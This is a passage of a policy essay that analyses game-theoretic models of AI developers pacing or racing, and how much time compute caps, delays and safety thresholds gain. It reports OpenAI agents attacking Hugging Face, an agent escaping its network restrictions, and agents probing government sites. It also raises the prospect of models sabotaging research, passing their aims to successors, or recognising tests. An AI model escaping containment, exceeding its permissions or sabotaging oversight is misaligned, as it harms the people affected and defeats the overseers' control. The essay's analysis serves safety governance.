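The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the companies get from racing together. They prefer to pace if the hazard exceeds this. With $g = 0.4$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, the cutoff is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. If time is measured in years, that is about an 11 per cent chance of disaster each year. If the hazard rises as the companies move further past safety, the same condition holds with an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

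Below this cutoff, no promise to pace forever would hold. Either company could race on its own and do at least as well as if both raced, because the rival could never get ahead of it. A second cutoff applies to a company whose rival never slows. If a leader level with safety drops from full speed to $g$, it gives up $(1-g)a$ in profit growth and avoids the hazard $\lambda$, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival as long as $\lambda$ is no more than $(1-g)a$, which is 0.30 in the example.

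| Hazard rate past the safety level | Chance of disaster in a year | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Below 11% | Both race; permanent pacing is impossible |
| 0.12 to 0.30 | 11% to 26% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.30 | Above 26% | Pacing; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

These cutoffs are high because the companies count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 0.05 both would race, with a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would be more willing to pace.

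In the middle range, whether to slow down depends on what each company expects of the other. One example has a hazard of 0.2, a discount rate of 0.3, and a leader that is six months ahead and level with safety. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the rival draws level after ten months. The slowdown is worth 3.97 years of the leader's current profit if the rival then slows to that pace too, but only 3.10 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to join it. Never slowing is worth 3.33. The leader therefore does better by slowing only if the rival slows too, and it has to decide ten months before it finds out. This is the kind of coordination problem Hassabis describes in his answer.

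A large lead makes restraint harder in this model. With the same numbers, a leader more than about 16 months ahead would keep racing even if it were certain that the rival would pace after catching up, because it would give up too much by letting that happen. Powell's argument about shifting power suggests that a secure lead should make delay easier. Both effects can be real, since a long lead removes the fear of being overtaken but also means the leader gives up more by accepting equality. American companies are two or three months apart, so the leader would give up little.

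Whether companies would pause also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. During a pause, they remain exposed to the hazard until safety catches up, and their profits stop growing. In the example, two evenly matched companies would pause if safety needed up to about 15 months to catch up, but would keep racing if it needed longer. Amodei has asked for an extra year or two of alignment work. If the gap is that large, companies like these might already be too far ahead of safety for self-interest to make them stop.

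Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive, because companies can then move faster without risk and have less to gain by racing. Raising $g$ from 0.4 to 0.7 halves both cutoffs, to 0.06 and 0.15. A leader that wants its rivals to hold back therefore has a reason to share its safety research.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

So far, each company could see the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time $L$ before it becomes public, earns money and creates risk. A company that secretly raced for that long would gain a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival could respond.

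Each company keeps to the pace because the other threatens to race forever once it sees a violation. This threat weakens as the lag $L$ grows, because a company that cheats keeps its lead even after its rival starts racing. With the earlier numbers, pacing can survive a lag of about three months if the hazard is 0.13, six months if it is 0.14, and a little over two years if it is 0.2. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to justify pacing. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above 0.30, but below 0.12 it would not last even with complete openness.

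An outside evaluator working inside each company, as METR has done, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. But the calculation probably understates the danger of secrecy because it treats a hidden model as harmless, even if the company is using it to build a successor.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing new capability, as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology. Once both companies have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

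If each company sees at once when the other stops, the frontier always ends between two limits. The upper limit is where a company would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same level. Once the companies reach that point, either can stop knowing that the other will see it and do the same, so neither goes further. The lower limit is where a company would stop if its rival had never advanced beyond its starting point. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the value of getting further ahead, so the last company still developing has at least as much reason to continue as one with no serious competitor.

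One of the paper's examples is a contest for market share. Each company's potential market grows at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology, and a more advanced company takes a larger share. When the companies are level, advancing raises profit at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 from the larger market and 0.5 from the larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. It reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time, which is the upper limit, and the lower limit is about 1.9. The chance that disaster has happened is 44 per cent by the lower limit and 78 per cent by the upper one.

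So companies can observe each other perfectly and coordinate on stopping, yet still run a very high risk before they stop. Much of the danger in this example comes from competition for market share. If each company received half the market regardless of its technology, the two limits would both be about 1.0, and the chance of disaster would be 22 per cent.

Slow detection can discourage companies from stopping. If each company learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, the one that stops first leaves its own technology at a standstill while its rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, neither wants to go first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster occurs. There is also an equilibrium in which they stop together, but nothing ensures that they will reach it.

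For a constant hazard, the longest average delay at which stopping first can still pay is

$$\frac{\lambda - a + b}{r a}$$

With a hazard of 1, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.25$ and a discount rate of 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time. This is surprisingly long, given that disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average. The limit is long because racing forever is worth only 1.18 units of current profit, while a joint stop is worth 10, so even a small chance of a joint stop is worth taking. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 7.

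When companies can quickly detect that a rival has stopped, they face a milder problem. Each would like to stop second, because it can move slightly ahead before it learns that the other has stopped. Both may therefore continue past the point where they want to stop. Faster detection reduces both the gain from holding out and the expected time they continue past that point.

### How much trust companies need

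A company may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that each company is either rational or "crazy", where a crazy company never stops, whatever it sees. The label can be unfair in practice, since a company that sincerely thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way.

The effect of trust depends on how quickly news travels. With the same numbers as before, a hazard of 1 and an average delay of two units of time, there are three levels:

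| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither company ever stops |
| About 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or neither may ever stop |
| Above about 17% | Two willing companies probably stop, and almost certainly do when trust is high |

When trust is low, stopping isn't worthwhile because the rival is too unlikely to stop in response. At intermediate levels of trust, a company will stop on an agreed date but won't go first. When trust is high, going first is worthwhile if the rival might otherwise wait too long to stop. If each company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, two willing companies have at most a 4.4 per cent chance of racing forever.

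These thresholds are low because racing forever is nearly worthless in the example. A company needs little trust in its rival before it makes sense to try stopping, but the risk to everyone can still be high. If each company has an even chance of being willing to stop, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them isn't. That company races until disaster strikes, even if the other stopped on the first day.

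Better monitoring can undermine a joint stop. If two companies have agreed to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster news means a company loses less by waiting for that proof. When each company puts the chance that its rival is willing at about 8 per cent, a joint stop is possible if news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. Between 2.3 and 0.6, a joint stop is impossible. Below 0.6, news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

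This warning about half-measures is sound, but it applies only if a company puts the chance that its rival will stop within a narrow range, about 7 to 12 per cent in this example. A company that puts the chance higher has no such reason to fear better monitoring.

### When greater danger fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy ends the game. Let $V$ be the value of a safe AGI, $\pi$ the probability that it is safe, $D$ the harm each player suffers if it isn't, and $I$ the cost of deploying. The player that comes second gets a share $S$ of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The leader's payoff is

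$$(1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

and the follower's is

$$S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A player deploys once leading is worth at least as much as following. Setting the two payoffs equal, the expected harm $(1-\pi)D$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$V = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

The size of the catastrophe does not affect a player's decision, because the follower suffers just as much as the leader if the system fails. A player therefore gains no protection by letting its rival go first.

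Suppose $I$ is 10, $\pi$ is 0.8 and the winner takes everything. Each player will then deploy once $V$ reaches 12.5. If $D$ is 100, deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only once $V$ exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", because players rush to deploy even though deployment leaves the winner worse off than if nobody had deployed. If $D$ rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 12.5 to 262.5. In this model, a more dangerous technology widens the region without delaying deployment.

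Greater danger can even make rivals deploy sooner if each trusts its own precautions more than the other's. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With $D$ at 100, it sees a benefit of 10 in keeping the rival from going first. That cancels the whole downside of deploying, so the player will deploy an AGI of any positive value. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race by itself and might accelerate it.

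Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its enemy also refrains, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In his AGI race, a player that waits lets its rival deploy. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which a large enough danger does make mutual restraint stable. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it and assume a rival will accelerate.

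That assumption produces the whole result. Tan compares going first with going second and never with a world in which neither player deploys. At a value of 20 and a $D$ of 100, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, but both would lose nothing if neither deployed. Suppose a player that waits sees a probability $q$ that its rival will deploy. In a winner-takes-all race, it should then deploy only if

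$$V > \frac{I + (1-q)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

The danger, $D$, stops affecting a player's choice only when $q$, the player's estimate of the chance that its rival will deploy, is exactly 1. When $D$ is 20, the player should hold back if it thinks that chance is below 70 per cent. When $D$ is 1,000, it should hold back unless it is more than 97 per cent sure that the rival will deploy. Greater danger therefore deters players who think there is even a modest chance that their rival will hold back too. Tan's conclusion holds for players who are certain that their rivals will deploy, but his model can't explain how they became certain.

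### Tan's two remedies

Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs. He proposes two ways to change them, each meant to make players wait until deployment would benefit the two of them combined. Since both suffer $D$ if the system fails, that point comes at a value of 62.5 in the example with $D$ at 100.

One remedy is a liability that falls only on the player that deploys, so that it no longer cancels out. A developer would put money in escrow or a catastrophe bond before deploying, and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the liability should be $2D$, or 200 in the example. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still raise the value at which players deploy.

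The required deposit may also be smaller than he thinks. In his formula, the developer loses the money only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in his description, the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as a liability of 200. However, a meaningful certificate depends on safety verification that nobody can yet do well.

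The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower is sure to receive 40 per cent of the value, the players will wait until the value reaches 62.5. The share has to rise towards one half as the catastrophe gets worse, and at one half nobody gains by going first. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", which commits the winner in advance to distributing part of its gains. The market-share example in *Racing to Ruin* supports this, since fixing each company's share greatly reduced the distance they raced. But the winner must be willing and able to pay after it has won, and a player that fears total domination has little reason to expect that.

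### Why the models disagree

In all three models, a disaster would ruin everyone. The table shows how they differ on whether fear of such a disaster leads to restraint.

| | Companies choose their speed | Companies stop for good | Tan's race to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the loser gets | Continuing profits | Continuing profits | Little or nothing |
| Can a rival respond? | Yes, once it can see | Yes, once it can see | No, the first deployment ends the game |
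| Can a company resume after holding back? | Yes | No | The model has no agreed pause |
| Effect of greater danger | Favours pacing | Shortens the race | No effect, or speeds it up |
| Effect of better observation | Favours pacing | Usually helps, but can hurt at low trust | Helps early on, but can hurt near the end |

A company's willingness to delay depends partly on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. A company that would keep most of its income after falling behind can risk waiting to see what its rival does. If second place means losing everything, even a small chance that the rival will go ahead can make waiting seem unwise.

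Observing a rival helps only if there is still time to respond. In the pacing model, a company that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and knowing this discourages the rival from cheating. In Tan's model, nothing a rival does after the first deployment can change the result. He thinks reliable monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI, because each could see that it had time. Near the end, the side that was behind might see from the monitoring that it was about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system first.

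A permanent stop is more reassuring than a temporary pause, because a rival that also stops doesn't have to worry about a sudden restart. But a pause lets a company resume racing to punish a rival that cheats. Fudenberg and Koh expect that reversible stopping could support much earlier stops than their model allows, and also races that go well past the model's upper limit.

Another difference is whether the danger ends when development does. If existing systems stay dangerous, a company compares the gain from advancing with the rise in the hazard divided by $r + \lambda$, where $r$ is the discount rate and $\lambda$ is the current hazard. Suppose advancing raises profit at a rate of 0.2, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is rising by 0.05 per unit of time. A company facing a hazard of 0.1 will stop, because 0.05 divided by 0.2 is 0.25, which exceeds the gain of 0.2. If the hazard is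 already 0.4, the result is only 0.1 and the company carries on, because it has so little future left to protect that a bit more danger hardly matters to it. Tan also finds that greater danger can prolong a race, but for a different reason.

### Companies and states

The pacing model fits rivalry between companies best. A company that comes second usually keeps customers and revenue, and it can restart a paused training run, as Anthropic expects to do after its six-week delay. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work something out is therefore reasonable, provided both companies think the danger is above the first cutoff. But a company can hide its best models for months, which weakens this case.

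More than two companies are developing frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh note that the reasoning behind their upper limit also applies to larger groups if everyone can see who has stopped, but trust becomes harder to maintain. If a company has four rivals and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent.

Tan's model is closer to how governments describe a race between states. A state may fear that it would lose its independence if it lost the race, and it can't appeal to a court if its rival cheats. Amodei's pessimism about an enforceable agreement with America's adversaries reflects the same difficulties. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first AGI would give its owner lasting dominance, which casts doubt on the assumption that the winner takes everything. Without lasting dominance, the follower's share would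 be well above zero, and the danger would matter again.

States also have a reason for restraint that companies lack. A disaster could kill a state's citizens, whereas a company in the pacing model loses only its profits. A government that believes the risk is real should therefore be willing to pace at a much lower level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. They may be too cautious about this, because the pacing model would describe two states that could observe each other's progress fairly quickly and did not expect whichever deployed first to win everything.

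None of the models includes AI that speeds up its own development. With such AI, a company that raced in secret might build a lead that kept growing after its rival responded, which would make hidden AI models much more damaging to pacing. The models also leave out theft and copying, and they treat the speed of safety research as fixed, so a company in them can't offer its rivals faster safety progress in return for restraint.

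Perhaps the most serious omission is disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose one company in the pacing example believes the hazard is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.08. The second company's estimate is below the cutoff of 0.12, so it will race whatever its rival does. The first would pace with a willing partner, but against a rival that never slows, it does best to race unless it thinks the hazard is above 0.30. Both companies therefore race, although the first thinks there is an 18 per cent chance of disaster every year. A promise from the first company to slow down would not change the second's decision, so the first would do better to spend its effort on evidence that could change the second's mind about the danger.

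## Choosing what to delay and estimating the time gained

A developer that decides to delay must choose which step to postpone. It can put off pretraining, keep a finished model out of its own AI research, limit which employees use it, or withhold it from the public. It can also adopt company-wide limits by capping the computing power it uses to make models more capable, or by setting a safety threshold that blocks training or deployment until safeguards are adequate.

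The table sets out what each brake does. Whatever continues during a delay can undo part of it.

| What the developer holds back | Main danger it addresses | Main cost | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Theft or misbehaviour of a model the company isn't ready for | The next model comes later | Research on methods, further training of existing models, sales |
| Use of a new model for AI research | Recursive self-improvement | Slower research | Research with older models, testing, release to customers |
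| Wider internal use | Unauthorised actions on the company's own systems | Staff work with weaker tools | Use by a few teams, training of other models |
| Public release | Misuse by customers, copying by rivals | Lost sales, and users go without | All internal work |
| Computing power for capability research | Capability growing faster than safety | Slower progress across the board | Sales, safety research, some capability research |
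| Training or deployment above a safety threshold | Whatever the safety assessment can detect | Hold-ups of unknown length | Everything below the threshold |

### OpenAI's two stops

OpenAI's delays in 2026 began because of dangers inside the company. In late July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on an unreleased model called Astra for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The company also paused some internal work on Astra and put off its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

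OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave a second reason, which was early evidence suggesting that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI put later training plans on hold while it improved its safeguards, and that it was also rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20 per cent in computing power.

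The improvements soon proved inadequate. On 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. It was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing the improvements a month earlier (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and also stopped running the most capable ones. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 23 October, four weeks after announcing the stop. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

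A stop like this has a clear purpose, which is to repair a known fault. But it starts only after something has gone wrong, and it ends when the company judges the repair good enough. OpenAI misjudged this in August. The company now expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

### Anthropic's four delays

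Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He adds that the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic also held back models it had already trained. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Its fourth delay is an experimental 14-day period in which it will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

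Amodei's own account is clear that the six-week delay applies to pretraining, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports it correctly. Some other news reports confused this delay with the held releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the held releases but describes the six weeks as a release delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes the six weeks as a pretraining delay in one place and a release delay in another.

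Delaying pretraining is a sensible way to gain time for security work, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose six weeks of work cut the monthly risk of theft from 1 per cent to half a per cent. The chance of theft over the two years after training would then fall from about 21 per cent to about 11 per cent. The delay would have this benefit even if it didn't slow AI progress.

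Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. That offers some reassurance against outright deception, but a real delay could still have come at a convenient time for Anthropic.

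### Overhang

If a developer limits one input to AI progress while the others keep growing, it builds up an overhang, which is unused progress that can produce a fast catch-up once the limit ends. Suppose a company trains no new models for a year but its researchers keep finding better methods at their usual speed. In the simplest case, the first model it trains afterwards is as good as it would have been without the pause.

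| When a capability would have arrived | If only training stops for a year | If training and research both stop for a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | After 12 months | After 15 months |
| After 9 months | After 12 months | After 21 months |
| After 15 months | After 15 months | After 27 months |

Stopping only training runs gains nine months before the nearest capability arrives, but no time before the furthest one. It also means that a year's progress arrives in a single step. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third in a year, and the company doubles its supply of chips, its next training run will be equivalent to one with six times the computing power of its last. Safety researchers will have had no intermediate models to learn from.

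The last column is too optimistic if the company keeps buying chips, because it can move faster when it restarts. Still, the column shows why the scope of a stop matters. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that a company could declare alone. It would cover either all the company's frontier training runs or those runs plus small-scale capability research, and staff would move to alignment and product work. Under the broader version, fewer new methods would be ready to use when training resumed.

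Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A limit on pretraining leaves better methods unused. A compute cap leaves chips that the company could move back to capability research, and a waiting period leaves a stronger model that it could start using for research at any moment. The unused methods are also dangerous because a rival could steal them and train with them immediately.

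Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the extra time gained now. The catch-up may also never happen if the limit lasts or the company lifts it gradually. This is a good answer to the claim that overhang makes every pause pointless, but it is less useful to a company that stops for a fixed period and then returns to full speed, particularly if it would reach the dangerous capabilities only after the stop ends.

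### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and argues for slowing it, has estimated how much time Anthropic's steps would gain. Its AI Futures Model simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI systems produce better AI, which then speeds up further research. The group compares when AI reaches certain milestones with and without a delay. It repeats the comparison for many possible values of the unknown quantities and reports the median.

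The earlier milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, is AI that, despite the name, matches the best people at AI research and can automate all of it. The later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task and could automate nearly all white-collar work. The table gives the group's estimates. They come from Lifland, except for the compute cap estimate, which is a rough one from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

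| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
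| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Cap of 15 per cent on computing power for capability research | A runaway acceleration of AI progress | About a year |

Lifland says the figures for the 60-to-90-day period are highly uncertain. They are also based on the assumption, which he considers generous, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company with a similar rule could release a series of small updates and argue that the rule covers none of them. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

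The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, in which case pretraining isn't limiting progress.

A waiting period is meant to slow the feedback that could make AI progress accelerate out of control. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme is recursive self-improvement with no person involved or able to understand the process. He proposes drawing a line between the two with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

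Some algebra shows how much time each wait costs. Suppose research runs at speed $v_1$ with the old model and $v_2$ with the new one, and that the next model takes longer than the waiting period to build. Researchers who have to use the old model for $d$ days finish later by

$$d\left(1-\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

A 14-day wait before using each new model delays research by seven days if the model doubles the speed of research, and by less than three days if it makes research a quarter faster. These delays add up over successive models, so four doublings would give a total delay of four weeks.

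A waiting period therefore has the most effect when each model speeds up research a lot, which is when extra time is most valuable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, argues that this should make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development, because they would expect it to slow progress very little. The group suggested a much longer wait of nine months. Customers might then get a new model before the company's own AI researchers could use it, so the public would have more warning of what was coming.

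Even a short wait gives a company time to test a model before it helps build its successor. A flawed model could sabotage the research it works on, or train the next model to share its aims. Two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious flaw of this kind, but subtle ones are much harder to find because models are getting better at recognising tests.

### Whether these steps are trivial

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, and that no progress happens during the waits. Humanity would then gain $6 \times 14 = 84$ days, though he suspects six generations is too high an estimate.

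Even that figure is generous, because it assumes that progress stops during each wait. If research continues with older models, at half the speed new ones would allow, six waits gain 42 days. AI Futures' estimate for the later milestone is lower still, at about four weeks. So Häggström is right that 14 days would do little to postpone the danger. Lifland agrees that waits need to be much longer, but sees some value in practising the technique.

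Amodei calls the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in so close a race. That is fair as a description of the commercial cost to Anthropic, which may lose sales to a company only two or three months behind if its next model reaches customers six weeks late. But AI Futures is measuring how much later dangerous AI arrives, and Amodei's point is little help in estimating that.

Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy what Anthropic does. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If every leading developer adopted a waiting period, a rival would have less chance to overtake the company that waited. The only evidence that recruits influence other companies in this way is his own account, and he has an obvious interest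 in believing it.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the 60-to-90-day period unless his competitors do. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. That would be right if waiting lowered the total risk, but a rival that catches up during the wait may deploy something worse. The objection is stronger against choosing 14 days, because a 30-day wait would also be short compared with Anthropic's lead, and Amodei doesn't seem to have explained why 30 days would be too long.

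### Caps on computing power

A compute cap slows all of a company's capability research, so it leaves fewer gaps than a delay to one training run. Larsen and Dean count experiments, data preparation and training towards the cap, along with any internal use of AI that supports them. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 19 per cent for serving customers. If it cuts capability research to 19 per cent, it can raise the customers' share to 51 per cent and non-capability research, which includes safety, from 4 per cent to 11 per cent.

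The cost to the company is therefore smaller than it looks, at least for a while, because it can sell more access to its existing models, although those models will improve more slowly. Larsen and Dean expect a 15 per cent cap to gain a year. They think that would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A cap set as a share of computing power also weakens as a company buys more chips. If the company's computing power doubles every year, 15 per cent of the total in two years will equal 60 per cent of today's total, nearly as much as the company in the example spends on capability research now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) mentions a cap of 10 per cent of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, which would not rise as a company bought more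 chips.

Companies could evade a cap by labelling capability research as safety research, and much real work mixes the two. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring each company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and to publish the code and results of the safety work with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then be funding work that also benefits its competitors. However, safety researchers may avoid testing the company's best methods for fear of giving them away, so the requirement would start at about 5 per cent and rise gradually.

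Someone would also have to check the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they use their computing power and have independent auditors confirm the reports. Lifland thinks even a waiting period needs such reports, because a company could break the rule by using chips that nobody was monitoring. The reports would also help settle doubts, like those Archimedes raised, about whether Anthropic's delay was real.

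A company can do more safety research without slowing its capability research by taking computing power from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capability research. In the model, if full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers and doing most of the extra safety work early cuts that chance to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also takes computing power from capability research.

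Those figures suggest that the extra safety work can matter more than the extra time. But the regulator in Gan's model sets a deadline for every capability, so the model can't show what a long slowdown would achieve. Its results also depend on how quickly computing power turns into safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well. The model does reveal a weakness in Larsen and Dean's example, where most of the computing power freed by the cap goes to customers.

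### Caps or safety thresholds

Amodei is open to compute caps but prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Johnson, Amodei likes the incentive this creates to build safer technology. A company with better safeguards can continue under a threshold, whereas a cap slows it as much as a careless competitor.

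OpenAI's leaders want something similar. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman has also said that developers should put off training unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the limits as a fancy way of saying there are none, since they can keep rising. That is too harsh if companies really must have the safeguards before proceeding, but the limits' effectiveness then depends on who decides whether a company has met that condition.

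Westover's objection to thresholds starts from this weakness. In one version he discusses, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must stop development if they are unconvinced. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Decisions would then rest on loose judgement under heavy pressure to keep going, and companies might carry on much as before, but with official approval.

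He adds that thresholds take effect too late. Companies would keep moving at full speed until they were close to the danger, and might then find that they couldn't stop as quickly as they expected. A rule that only blocks deployments also does nothing to protect methods that a rival could steal in the meantime. Slowing down now requires sacrifice, so it shows other companies and countries that a developer is serious. A promise to stop later is hard to believe because it is so easy to make.

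Westover would start with simple limits, such as a rule that companies may not use any model less than six months old for AI research. He accepts that a threshold might stop a company for too long, because auditors could demand proof that nobody can supply while a hostile country catches up.

AI Futures was more favourable to thresholds in August. *How to pace the US frontier* treats a limit on each company's total risk, set by independent assessors, as probably the best system if governments could run it well. A fixed compute cap gains most of its time while AI is relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A risk limit would also reward precautions other than slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model immediately.

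But a limit might still allow a lot of danger. In its example, the group suggests a maximum risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each company, in a world where full speed would carry a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe within 18 months would be about 42 per cent. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The assessors would also need to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one, which no current test can do.

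OpenAI's experience partly supports each side. The company slowed down in August partly because of evidence about one of its own thresholds, so thresholds can affect what a company does. But it was rewriting its rules at the time, and the safeguards it had announced failed a month later. Outside auditors might have been stricter, though they would have had the same unreliable tests.

Limits on things auditors can measure are therefore the better choice for now. Auditors can check a company's computing power and the age of the models it uses much more easily than they can check whether its next model is safe. These limits also start to gain time immediately, although the amount is uncertain. Amodei's point about incentives still holds, and a regulator could address it by raising the cap for a company whose auditors find a growing share of planted flaws in each new model.

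## Using the time and deciding when the delay ends

A delay created by a compute cap or waiting period lowers the risk only if people use the time for safety work. Alignment research changes how the system tends to behave, and safety verification shows whether the change worked. Security keeps thieves from taking the model's weights, and misuse safeguards stop customers from using the model to cause harm. People outside the company also need to fix weaknesses that the model would help attackers exploit, such as flaws in widely used software.

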